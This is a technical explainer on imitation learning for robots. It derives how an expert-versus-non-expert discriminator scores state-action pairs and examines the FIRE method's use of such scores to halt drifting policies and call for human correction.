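# Detecting out-of-distribution states in imitation learning with an expert/non-expert discriminator, and how this relates to adversarial imitation

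## Imitation learning and why its policies drift into unfamiliar states

Imitation learning trains a machine, most often a robot, by example. A person or an existing controller performs a task many times, a computer records each attempt, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that reproduces the behaviour. It is attractive when people can do a task but would struggle to program it. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) count ALVINN among its earliest successes. In this Carnegie Mellon University project from the late 1980s, a small neural network learned to drive a vehicle from images of the road.

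The learned rule is reliable only near the situations in the demonstrations. A robot can drift away from those situations in the middle of a task, and it may then act poorly without any outward sign that something has changed. One response to this drift is to train a separate classifier, called a discriminator, to tell expert behaviour from non-expert behaviour, and to halt the robot when its behaviour stops looking expert. Adversarial imitation learning is also motivated by drift, but it uses the same kind of classifier to train the robot's rule.

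### A block, a plate and a cloned policy

A robot arm has to pick up a block and place it on a plate. The *state* at any moment is a list of numbers giving the joint angles, the opening of the gripper, and the positions of the block and the plate. An *action* is the arm's next small command, such as "move two centimetres down" or "close the gripper". A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each state. A *rollout* is the record of every state and action in one run of the policy from start to finish. For the block task, a rollout might take 80 steps.

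In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy examples called *expert demonstrations*. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes teleoperation as the most direct way to collect them. A human steers the robot with a joystick or keyboard while the computer stores each state with the action the human chose. Fifty demonstrations of 80 steps would give 4,000 such pairs. "Expert" here means only "the one to copy". Human demonstrators overshoot and hesitate, and a policy that copies them perfectly will do the same.

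*Behavioural cloning* treats the stored pairs as an ordinary supervised learning problem, with the state as input and the expert's action as the correct output. For continuous actions such as gripper movements the usual loss is the squared error, averaged over the N stored pairs:

L(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Here π(sᵢ) is the action the policy proposes in the i-th demonstrated state, and aᵢ is the action the expert took there. If the expert moved the gripper 2 cm down and the policy proposes 1.5 cm down and 0.5 cm to the right, that pair adds 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the sum. Training adjusts the network to make the average over all pairs small. The average includes only demonstrated states, so a low loss doesn't show what the policy will do in other states.

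### How small errors compound

Supervised learning normally assumes that a model's inputs in use come from the same distribution as its training data. A policy's actions break this assumption because they affect which states come next. Suppose the cloned policy lowers the gripper a centimetre too far to the left, so the fingers close on a corner and the block tips onto its edge. The expert never tipped the block, so no demonstration contains a tipped block or the action that would right it. The network still outputs an action, probably a bad one, and the next state is even less like those in the demonstrations.

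Researchers use the term *covariate shift* for the mismatch between the distribution of states a policy meets in use and the distribution in its training data. Some mismatch is normal because, as Osa and colleagues point out, demonstrations covering every situation would be too expensive to collect. Santana lists several possible causes of the first small deviation: too small a network, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, delayed motor commands and inconsistent demonstrators. More data does not fix all of these. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) challenges the common theoretical assumption that the learner could in principle match the expert in every state. Often it cannot, for example because a self-driving car perceives the road differently from a human driver.

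The *occupancy measure* of a policy is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted: ρ(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), where γ is a number slightly below 1. Drift is the growing gap between the expert's occupancy measure and the clone's. An *out-of-distribution state* is one that is rare or absent in the policy's training data, such as the state with the tipped block.

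How bad can it get? Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where T is the horizon (the number of steps), J(π) is the total expected cost of a rollout of the policy, J(π*) is the same for the expert, and ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that *the expert* visits. The cost of a single step lies between 0 and 1.

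The bound is easy to derive if the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same state. Until its first error, the policy does exactly what the expert would do, so it only visits states that the expert might visit. The chance of any error in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After an error, every remaining step could go wrong, and there are at most T of them. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

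For the block task, suppose the per-step error rate ε is 1% and a rollout lasts T = 80 steps. If errors occur independently, about 45% of rollouts (0.99⁸⁰) contain no errors and about 55% contain at least one. If errors did not affect later steps, the average loss would be 80 × 0.01 = 0.8 steps per rollout. If the first error always ruined every step after it, the average loss would be about 25 steps. The bound allows an average loss of up to 64 steps.

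That figure is an upper bound and a poor estimate of the actual cost. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, because in some problems the cost does grow with the square of the horizon, but much depends on whether mistakes can be undone. They measure this with u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The expert needs only a few extra steps to recover if the policy nudges the block a centimetre, but the whole task is lost if the policy knocks it off the table. For a policy with error rate ε on the states that it visits itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, which is linear in T so long as u stays small.

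Robots pose a more serious problem, because the quadratic bound counts each action as right or wrong. That makes sense for a choice between "left" and "right", but a network almost never exactly reproduces an expert's movement in centimetres, so ε would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies this case and shows that error can grow faster than quadratically. It presents control problems in which disturbances die out on their own and the expert is smooth and deterministic, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator suffers an execution error exponentially larger, in the horizon, than its error on the expert's data. If the system itself is unstable, there are problems in which no method that learns from expert trajectories alone can avoid this exponential growth. These are also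 worst cases. The same paper proves that plain cloning does well when the expert's trajectories are sufficiently spread out, so real tasks probably vary widely between these extremes.

### Asking the expert to relabel

If the trouble is that the policy visits states without labels, the obvious repair is to label them. This is the idea of DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. It works in rounds:

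1. Train a policy by behavioural cloning on the demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it visits, including the bad ones.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

In the first rounds, the expert can also share control. A coin toss at each step decides whose action the robot executes, and the expert's share shrinks as the policy improves. In the block task, DAgger would record the tipped block, and the expert would supply the action that rights it. Under suitable assumptions, some policy in the sequence attains the linear guarantee, with cost growing as uT times the error achievable on the collected data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, cautions that the guarantee depends on assumptions about the learning algorithm and about how low the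 error can be at the visited states, and that it does not cover performance from a finite amount of data.

DAgger needs an expert who can label any state, as often as asked. In one of the original experiments, on the video game Super Mario Bros., the expert was a near-optimal planning program, which can easily label thousands of states. This is much harder for a human, who would have to label 1,600 states for a single round of twenty rollouts of the block task.

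The labels are also likely to be poor. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020) observes that a person labelling recorded states gets no feedback on whether the size of an action is right, whereas people normally steer by watching the effect of each action and correcting it. Someone looking at a still image of a gripper beside a tipped block can say "go right", but hardly "1.3 cm right and 4 degrees clockwise". Sharing control during the rollout has limited benefit because, as *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues, the human experiences the switching between human and policy as a lag in the controls and starts to overcorrect, much as pilots can set an aircraft oscillating. Collecting failures also requires letting the half-trained policy fail, which is acceptable in a video game but much less so with a real arm next to real objects.

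*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two measures that may avoid the need to query the expert repeatedly. In action chunking, the policy executes a short sequence of actions without consulting the state in between. This prevents errors from compounding exponentially if the robot's underlying dynamics are stable, as they often are when a low-level controller tracks commanded positions. The other measure is to add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations, so that the data include small deviations and the expert's recoveries from them. On a simulated running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly. Both measures slow the growth of errors, but neither gives an operator a way to detect during a rollout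 that it is going wrong.

### Correcting the robot while it moves

In HG-DAgger (for "human-gated"), a method by Kelly and colleagues, a human instead watches the robot while the policy runs. When the human judges that the robot has entered an unsafe region, they take full control, steer it back to safety and return control to the policy. Only the actions from these recoveries go into the training data. The human feels the effect of each command, so the labels should be better than labels given to recorded states.

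The team tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. Each method started with a policy cloned from 10,000 expert actions, then received about 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning, as measured by collisions and road departures. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy was in control more often. The team suspected that perceived lag was making the human's labels worse, but did not test this separately.

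Ablett and colleagues point out that an expert supervising a policy must stay vigilant through every rollout, for an unknown number of rollouts, and intervene in time. But people react with a delay and get tired. Kelly and colleagues concede in a footnote that their method does not suit domains where the expert cannot quickly recognise and respond to a dangerous situation. A policy that succeeds 95 times in 100 is in a way the worst to supervise, since the expert watches an average of nineteen uneventful rollouts for each one that needs intervention.

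So it would help if the robot could call for the human. Some methods already do this by training several copies of the policy and asking for help when the copies disagree. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) questions this approach because high disagreement may not coincide with the moments when a human would step in, and the estimates can fluctuate during training. FIRE, the system that Ablett and colleagues built, uses a discriminator instead. Any such detector is a *run-time alarm*, which monitors the rollout as it happens and stops it when failure looks likely. Stopping is only safe in slow tasks, such as placing a block on a plate, where the arm can halt at any point without making matters worse.

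### Scoring an alarm

An alarm can miss a failure or interrupt a successful rollout, so a single accuracy percentage is not much use. The *true positive rate* is the share of failed rollouts that the alarm flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of successful rollouts that it flags. Most detectors output a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Making the threshold more sensitive raises both rates. The *ROC curve* plots the true positive rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. Random guessing produces a diagonal line, while a good detector's curve bends towards the corner where the true positive rate is 100% and the false alarm rate is 0%.

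*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures an alarm catches and the share of successes it leaves unflagged. Suppose the robot attempts the block task 100 times and fails 10 times. An alarm that never sounds is right 90 times out of 100, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the same as random guessing. An alarm that catches 8 of the 10 failures and interrupts 9 of the 90 successes has a true positive rate of 80%, a false alarm rate of 10% and a balanced accuracy of 85%.

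A reported rate can refer to steps or to whole rollouts, and the two can differ greatly. An alarm that checks all 80 steps of a rollout, with an independent 1% chance of misfiring at each, will interrupt about 55% of successful rollouts (1 − 0.99^80). These measures also don't account for timing unless the experimenter sets a deadline. Without one, an alarm that sounds after the block has hit the floor still counts as catching the failure.

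## What a classifier of expert and non-expert behaviour measures

A discriminator D(s,a) takes a state-action pair and returns a score between 0 (non-expert) and 1 (expert). Training one for the block task requires expert pairs, taken from the demonstrations, and non-expert pairs. The non-expert pairs often come from rollouts of the cloned policy, but any behaviour the expert did not produce will work. The procedure Santana describes labels expert pairs 1 and non-expert pairs 0, then trains a neural network to predict the label using small random batches of the combined data.

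Under ideal conditions, the classifier's score only compares how common a pair is in the expert data with how common it is in the non-expert data. A score of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean that the robot has an 80% chance of failing, or that it has rarely been in this situation before.

### Deriving the ideal score

The usual training loss is *cross-entropy*. An expert pair adds −log D(s,a) to the loss and a non-expert pair adds −log(1 − D(s,a)), so confident mistakes add a large loss. With natural logarithms, an expert pair that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1, while one that scores 0.01 adds about 4.6.

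Let p_E(s,a) be the density of a pair in the expert data and p_N(s,a) its density in the non-expert data. If there were only a few kinds of pair, these would simply be the share of each dataset that each kind makes up. Assume for now that the two datasets are the same size, and that the network is flexible enough to give each pair its own score without affecting the score of any other. Each pair's contribution to the loss can then be minimised separately:

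1. The contribution of one pair is ℓ(D) = −p_E log D − p_N log(1 − D).
2. Its derivative with respect to D is −p_E/D + p_N/(1 − D).
3. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so p_E(1 − D) = p_N D.
4. Solving for D gives **D(s,a) = p_E(s,a) / (p_E(s,a) + p_N(s,a))**.

The second derivative, p_E/D² + p_N/(1 − D)², is positive, so this is a minimum. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) derives the same formula for generative adversarial networks, in which a discriminator learns to separate real data from the output of a second network. *RILe* (2024), which introduces an imitation learning method, proves the formula for the state-action pairs of an expert and a student policy.

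*Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Baram, Anschel and Mannor, 2016) also derives the formula from Bayes' rule. If we choose one of the two datasets by tossing a fair coin and draw the pair (s,a) from it at random, D(s,a) is the probability that the pair came from the expert dataset. This probability doesn't take the outcome of the rollout into account.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by p_N gives D = r/(1 + r), where r = p_E/p_N is the density ratio. Rearranging gives r = D/(1 − D), so a score of 0.8 means that the pair is four times as common in the expert data as in the non-expert data. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, note that estimating a density ratio and estimating a class probability are therefore the same problem. This is useful because estimating either density by itself is hard when a state has dozens of coordinates,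 whereas training a classifier is routine. *DexDICE* (2026), for example, trains two such classifiers against a shared comparison dataset and converts each score to a ratio with D/(1 − D).

### A road with four cells

In a simple example, a car drives on a straight road with a ditch beside it and a field beyond the ditch. The action is always "drive straight on", so state-action pairs differ only in the car's position. The expert mostly keeps to the centre of the road. The non-expert data come from a poor policy that spends 40% of its time in the ditch.

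| Cell | Expert visits (p_E) | Non-expert visits (p_N) | D with equal amounts of data | D with nine non-expert pairs per expert pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Edge | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Ditch | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Far side | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

With 100 pairs from each source, the centre contains 80 expert pairs and 40 non-expert pairs, so the best score is 80/120 = 0.67. A more confident score would increase the loss. At D = 0.9, the 120 pairs in the centre add about 101 to the loss, compared with 76 at D = 0.67, because the loss on the 40 non-expert pairs rises sharply. *Generative Adversarial Network for Probabilistic Forecast of Random Dynamical System* (2021) gives the same rule for any division of the data into cells, with the score in each cell depending only on the relative frequency of the two kinds of sample there.

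Driving in the centre is the expert's most typical behaviour, but it scores only 0.67 because the non-expert often does it too. To score close to 1, behaviour has to be common in the expert data and nearly absent from the non-expert data. The score therefore also depends on which non-expert data are used. If the non-expert spent 80% of its time in the ditch and 10% each in the centre and at the edge, the centre's score would rise to 0.89 and the edge's to 0.67. If the non-expert data matched the expert's exactly, every visited cell would score 0.5, which is the goal of adversarial training.

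State-action pairs outside both datasets have no effect on the loss, so training does not directly determine their scores. This is why the derivation in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* assumes that both densities are above zero everywhere. The network still outputs a score for these pairs, and that score determines whether the detector catches a kind of failure missing from its training data.

The example also shows why D does not measure novelty. The edge and the ditch are equally familiar, each making up 20% of the pairs in the combined data, but D is 0.50 at the edge and 0 in the ditch. A cell that made up one pair in a million in each dataset would also score 0.50. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (Yoon and Seo, 2026) trains a discriminator of this kind but doesn't use it to detect unfamiliar states. Instead, it estimates the density of states in each dataset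 separately, averages the two densities, and reports a shift when the average stays low for a number of steps. In the road example, this average would be 0.6 in the centre, 0.2 at the edge, 0.2 in the ditch and 0 on the far side. It would identify the far side as unfamiliar, which D cannot reliably do, but it would not distinguish the ditch from the edge.

D is also not a probability of failure, because the loss does not account for whether a rollout succeeded. If a cloned policy reliably places the block on the plate by a route the expert never took, every pair on that route is non-expert data with an ideal score of 0.

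### More data from one class than from the other

The derivation assumed equal amounts of expert and non-expert data, which is rare in robotics because demonstrations take human effort, while every run of the policy adds non-expert pairs. In the block task, 450 rollouts of the policy would add 36,000 non-expert pairs, nine for each of the 4,000 expert pairs.

If n_E and n_N are the numbers of pairs, the same four steps now lead to

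D(s,a) = n_E p_E / (n_E p_E + n_N p_N)

On the road, the classifier's output falls to 0.80/(0.80 + 9 × 0.40) = 0.18 at the centre and to 0.10 at the edge. An alarm with a cut-off of 0.5 would flag the expert's most common position, even though the car and the expert behave as before and only the size of one dataset has changed.

The imbalance can also hide bad behaviour. Early in training, fifty demonstrations and only five rollouts might give ten expert pairs for each non-expert pair. A cell with 5% of the expert's visits and 40% of the non-expert's should score 0.11, but the classifier would give it 0.56 and the alarm would not go off. A fixed cut-off could therefore be too lenient at first and too strict later, as the robot collects more data.

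For an ideal classifier the correction is simple. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan multiply by the ratio of the sample sizes:

p_E/p_N = D/(1 − D) × n_N/n_E

For the centre this gives 0.18/0.82 × 9 = 2, the correct density ratio, and 2/(1 + 2) gives the balanced score of 0.67. An engineer could instead leave the scores unchanged and move the cut-off from 0.5 to the expert share of the data, here 0.10. An engineer could also correct the imbalance during training, either by drawing equally many pairs from each dataset for every batch or by giving each expert pair nine times the weight of a non-expert pair.

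Correcting afterwards is less dependable with a real classifier. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites experiments in which ratios from binary classifiers were severely biased when the sample sizes were unequal or the two distributions overlapped poorly. In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019), naive training on unbalanced image data pushed the classifier towards assigning every image to the larger dataset. If that happens in the road example, the centre and the ditch both score near 0, and multiplying by nine cannot recover a difference that the network never learned. Balancing the batches is probably safer, although the network then trains on each of the few expert pairs many times and may memorise them.

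Yoon and Seo address the problem by adding a second term to the loss. They make rough, direct estimates of p_E and p_N, then penalise the discriminator for deviating from the score those estimates imply. The penalty fades during training because the estimates are most useful early on, when the discriminator is still poor. With a million non-expert pairs and varying amounts of expert data, their discriminator converged faster and more steadily than one without the penalty, most clearly when expert data were scarce. They tested it on simulated walking and running robots, measuring how well the classifier separated the datasets and how well the resulting policies performed. They did not measure how often an alarm based on the classifier would be right.

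### When the classifier separates the datasets too well

Even balanced data may not produce a score of 0.67 in the centre of the road. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, deep networks tend to identify the correct class but give it too extreme a probability. A common remedy is *one-sided label smoothing*, which lowers the training target for expert pairs from 1 to 0.9 and leaves the non-expert target at 0. This multiplies the ideal score by 0.9, so the score becomes 0.60 in the centre and 0.45 at the edge. An alarm's cut-off would also need to be lowered to 0.45, or the alarm would start flagging the edge.

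Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, give a deeper reason to expect extreme scores. They prove that when two distributions occupy separate regions, a perfect discriminator exists that outputs 1 on all of one and 0 on all of the other. The same holds when the distributions lie on thin surfaces that cross without lining up, even if the surfaces are very close together. The researchers also trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes over its data, froze it, and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 training steps, even though the generators trained for longer produced remarkably good images.

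Something similar could happen with a robot. A deterministic policy outputs exactly one action in each state, so all its state-action pairs lie on a thin surface in the space of possible pairs. A human's slightly shaky joystick movements almost never fall exactly on that surface. A flexible enough discriminator could use the shakiness to distinguish the human from the robot and score all the robot's actions near 0, even the good ones. An alarm would then interrupt every rollout. The score of 0.67 depends on the network grouping nearby pairs together, as the four cells do by construction.

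How much a network pools depends on its size, when training stops and how much data there is. According to the paper on random dynamical systems, a discriminator's score at a point depends on the number of samples around it, so the number of dimensions becomes a problem. Two hundred pairs can easily fill four cells, but dividing each of twenty coordinates in half gives about a million cells, and 40,000 pairs would leave at least 96% of them empty.

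### An unusual state or an unusual action

A low score does not show what is wrong with a pair. Baram and colleagues separate two possible causes by splitting each density into the probability of reaching the state and the probability of choosing the action there: p(s,a) = p(s) × p(a|s). Their D is the probability that the pair came from the learner. With the scale turned round so that 1 means expert, their result is

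D(s,a) = 1 / (1 + [p_N(s)/p_E(s)] × [p_N(a|s)/p_E(a|s)])

The ratio in the left-hand brackets indicates whether the expert visits the state, and the ratio in the right-hand brackets indicates whether the expert takes the action in that state. The score depends only on their product.

Suppose the gripper is well to the left of the block, a position four times as common in the clone's rollouts as in the demonstrations. The clone moves right, which it does from there as often as the expert. The state ratio is 4, the action ratio is 1, and D = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Now suppose the gripper is directly above the block, which is equally common in both datasets, but the clone closes its fingers too early, which it does from there four times as often as the expert. The state ratio is 1, the action ratio is 4, and D is again 0.2. D is therefore the same for a sensible correction from an awkward position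 as for a mistake from a good one.

The two ratios can also cancel. If the expert spends four times as much of its time in some state as the clone does, the state ratio is 1/4. If the clone is four times as likely as the expert to take a particular action there, the action ratio is 4, so the product is 1 and D = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A cut-off of 0.5 can therefore miss a suspicious action in a state that the expert visits more often than the clone does.

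Ablett and colleagues base FIRE's cut-off of 0.5 on the premise that an optimal discriminator gives the expert's action a score of at least 0.5 in every state. This does not follow from the formula in general. In the example of the gripper to the left of the block, the expert's action scores 0.2. The premise holds if the expert is deterministic and each state is at least as common in the expert data as in the non-expert data, because the expert's action in that state is then also at least as common in the expert data. But when the clone drifts, it visits some states far more often than the expert does. Stopping the robot in those states may still be sensible, since they often come before a failure, but the reason would be the robot's position and not its action.

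Separating the parts would help to explain an alarm. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [p_E(s,a)/p_N(s,a)] = log [p_E(s)/p_N(s)] + log [p_E(a|s)/p_N(a|s)]

A second classifier, given only the state, estimates the first term on the right, and subtracting this estimate from the left-hand side gives the action term. If both classifiers output 0.2, the state alone caused the alarm, and the operator might guide the arm back to a familiar position. If the state classifier outputs 0.5 and the full classifier outputs 0.2, the action caused the alarm, and the policy needs a demonstration of what to do in that state. The subtraction combines the errors of two networks, so it will be less reliable than either score alone.

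In *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, Uchibe and Doya (2020) train two discriminators along these lines. One receives only the state. The other receives the state, the action and the next state, and uses the state discriminator's output in its formula. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a target using camera images, they found both discriminators vital when the learner started from different positions than the expert. The split should matter in such a case because the state ratio is far from 1 at the first step, before the robot has acted. However, they aimed to train a policy and did not test whether the split makes alarms easier to interpret.

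### Choosing what the classifier receives

Some discriminators don't take the action as input, often because the demonstrations are videos that don't include the expert's commands. When a discriminator is used as an alarm, its inputs determine which problems can lower its score.

| Input | What can lower the score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State only, D(s) | The robot is somewhere more typical of non-expert behaviour | A bad action, until it changes the state |
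| State and action, D(s,a) | An unusual position or an unusual command, before the robot carries it out | A good command with a bad result, until the next state |
| State and next state, D(s,s′) | A movement or result more typical of non-expert behaviour | A bad command whose immediate result looks normal |

A gripper that slips shows the differences. Suppose the state records where the block is but not how hard the fingers press, and the state in which the fingers are around the block is equally common in both datasets. A firm grip slips 2% of the time and a weak grip slips 50% of the time. The expert always grips firmly, so it loses the block in 2% of its attempts. The clone grips firmly half the time and weakly half the time, so it loses the block in 26% of its attempts.

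If the clone chooses a weak grip, the state-action classifier gives a score of 0 immediately, because the expert never does this. The transition classifier can't score the step until the result is known. If the block stays in place, it gives 0.98/(0.98 + 0.74) = 0.57 and doesn't detect the weak grip. If the clone grips firmly and the block slips anyway, the state-action classifier gives 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, because the expert also grips firmly. The transition classifier gives 0.02/(0.02 + 0.26) = 0.07, because slips are much more common with the clone. The state-action classifier can still detect the slip one step later, when the block's new position becomes part of the state.

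In the ideal case, a classifier with all three inputs, D(s,a,s′), gives the same score as one that sees only the state and action. The same physics governs the expert and the clone, so the probability of the next state given the state and action is identical in both datasets and cancels from the ratio. After a firm grip that slips, the score is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.67 with or without the next state. Uchibe and Doya drop the next state for this reason when they compare their discriminator with the ideal formula. The next state would add information only if the recorded state left out something relevant, such as a worn finger pad, that differed between the two datasets.

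Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space*, compare several discriminator inputs that contain no actions, mainly in small grid worlds where the expert and the learner may move in different ways. Single states worked reasonably well only with many expert observations, which they attribute to a single state's lack of information about how the agent moves. Consecutive states contain too much of this information, because a short movement reveals the action. If the expert can only move along rows and columns while the learner can also move diagonally, the discriminator can recognise the learner by its diagonal steps, even when these are the best moves available. An alarm trained on demonstrations from a different robot arm could raise false alarms for the same reason.

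Their alternative is to pair the current state with one from a random earlier time. This keeps information about the path but hides most of the small movements that identify the agent. Żołna and colleagues used the scores to reward a learner, not to raise an alarm, but the idea might suit one kind of failure that is hard to detect from the other inputs. When an arm hovers above the block, both its state and its very small movements are ordinary, so only a comparison with its position ten steps earlier shows that it has stopped making progress.

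## FIRE: halting a robot when its behaviour stops looking expert

FIRE (Failure Identification to Reduce Expert burden) uses a discriminator to decide when a robot should stop and wait for a human. The human takes over by remote control, and the recorded correction helps train both the policy and the discriminator. HG-DAgger already collected corrections this way, but relied on the human to notice that something was going wrong. Ablett and colleagues aimed to automate this detection.

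### The training loop

FIRE keeps two datasets. The expert dataset starts with the demonstrations, and the policy dataset holds the state-action pairs that the policy itself produces. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Run the cloned policy until it has produced about 10,000 state-action pairs. This takes about 125 rollouts, or 15 minutes, and supplies the discriminator's first negative examples.
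3. Start a new rollout with the alarm switched on. At every step, the discriminator scores the current state together with the action the policy proposes.
4. If the last β scores are all below 0.5, halt the robot and ask the human whether it is going to fail.
5. If the human answers yes, they steer the robot to a state from which they think the policy can finish the task, and every pair from this correction joins the expert dataset. If the human answers no, the policy carries on.
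6. After the rollout, train the discriminator and the policy for as many gradient steps as the rollout had time steps, then go back to step 3.

The policy also retrains on the whole expert dataset each time the dataset grows by 500 pairs. Retraining starts from the current network, which worked better than starting from scratch. Ablett and colleagues suspect this is because the corrections address the mistakes of one particular policy, and a new network would make different mistakes.

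The policy dataset keeps successful rollouts as well as failed ones, so most of what the robot does right still counts as non-expert. The exception is the final pair of a successful rollout, which goes into the expert dataset even if the policy chose the action, so that the discriminator learns to give finished tasks a high score.

The expert dataset is smaller at first, with at most 4,000 pairs, and only about 1,000 in a task that started with 15 demonstrations. Training draws random batches from each dataset, which removes the imbalance if the batches are the same size. Ablett and colleagues also add a gradient penalty, a term in the loss that discourages the score from changing too steeply between similar pairs. This should make the discriminator less likely to memorise individual demonstrations, but it also means that training no longer pushes the scores exactly towards the ideal density-ratio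 formula.

The loss printed in the FIRE paper appears to contain an error. As written, the discriminator minimises the sum of log D over policy pairs and log(1 − D) over expert pairs. This sum has no minimum, because it falls without limit as D approaches 0 on policy pairs or 1 on expert pairs. The paper calls the loss cross-entropy, and the rest of the method makes sense with the standard cross-entropy loss.

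### Counting consecutive low scores

With a perfect discriminator, Ablett and colleagues would flag any single pair that scores below 0.5. A trained discriminator makes errors, so they wait for β low scores in a row. Suppose β = 3 and the scores are 0.62, 0.41, 0.38, 0.55, 0.44, 0.30 and 0.28. The first two low scores have no effect because 0.55 interrupts the run, and they flag the behaviour at the seventh step.

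A short calculation shows why this could help. If each step of a successful 80-step rollout has an independent 20% chance of a low score, an alarm that reacts to a single low score would interrupt practically every successful rollout. An alarm that requires five low scores in a row would interrupt at most 2.4% of them, because such a run has a 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, chance of starting at any given step, and there are 76 possible starting steps.

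Real scores are not independent, since a robot's state changes little in a tenth of a second. If the discriminator misclassifies one state, it will probably misclassify the next ten too. This may be why the useful values of β in the experiments were 30 or more.

The rule discards a lot of information. Scores of 0.49 and 0.01 count the same, and a single 0.51 among forty very low scores resets the count to zero. Requiring, say, 25 low scores out of the last 30 would be less fragile, but Ablett and colleagues did not try such alternatives. They wanted to find out whether a very simple rule could predict failures.

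### How the human's answers change β

A good value of β depends on the task, on how accurate the discriminator currently is, and on how much risk the operator accepts. FIRE therefore adjusts it during use, starting from 20:

| What happens | Change to β | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds and the human agrees that the robot would fail | none | none |
| The alarm sounds and the human disagrees (false alarm) | +1 | less sensitive |
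| The human stops the robot before any alarm (miss) | −3 | more sensitive |

Ten false alarms and two misses would take β from 20 to 24. A miss has the larger effect because it either lets the robot fail or forces the human to react quickly, whereas after a false alarm the human only has to let the robot continue. These settings also determine where β settles. It stops drifting when the rises and falls cancel, which happens at three false alarms per miss. The operator is in effect choosing a ratio between two kinds of error, and neither error rate has a guaranteed limit. (Conformal methods, which some later detectors use, do set a limit on false alarms.)

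Someone still has to watch the robot, which is a weakness given FIRE's purpose, because β falls only when the human stops the robot without a prompt. An operator who looks away and trusts the alarm will report false alarms but no misses, so β can only rise. An unflagged failure could lower β automatically, since FIRE already assumes a signal at the end of each rollout that records whether the task succeeded. The published algorithm does not use the signal for this.

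If followed literally, the algorithm also repeats its false alarms. When the human rejects an alarm and β rises by one, another low score makes the run one step longer too, so the alarm sounds again. This would continue at every step until a score reached 0.5. A working implementation presumably restarts the count after each answer, but the published steps don't include this.

### Does an expert's action always score at least 0.5?

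The cut-off of 0.5 comes from a claim about ideal discriminators, for which Ablett and colleagues cite *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014). In an earlier version of the FIRE paper, they claim that the expert's action scores exactly 0.5 in every state and the actions of any other policy score less. In the revision dated 10 August 2020, they restrict this to the case where both the policy and the discriminator are optimal. For an imperfect policy and an optimal discriminator, they claim only that the expert's action scores at least 0.5 in every state.

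Neither claim follows from the cited theorems. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that a discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere when the generator reproduces the data exactly. For a robot, this would require a policy that behaves just like the expert, so the policy's own pairs would also score 0.5 and the alarm would have nothing to detect. They also note that the discriminator need not be defined where neither source produces data, so the theorem doesn't imply that a third policy would score below 0.5.

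The revised claim also conflicts with the density-ratio formula, as the example of the gripper to the left of the block showed. To find the exact condition, suppose that the expert is deterministic and that actions come from a short list. Let p_E(s) and p_N(s) be the shares of the expert and policy data that fall in state s, and let q(s) be the share of the policy's visits to s in which it takes the expert's action. The formula then gives

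D(s, expert's action) = p_E(s) / (p_E(s) + q(s) p_N(s))

The expert's action scores at least 0.5 only if p_E(s) ≥ q(s) p_N(s). Suppose the gripper is pressed against the rim of the plate in 1% of the expert data and 5% of the policy data. If the policy takes the expert's action there half the time, that action scores 0.01/(0.01 + 0.025) = 0.29 and counts towards an alarm. If the policy takes it only a tenth of the time, the score is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.005) = 0.67. The claim therefore fails when the robot often reaches an awkward state and frequently takes the expert's action there.

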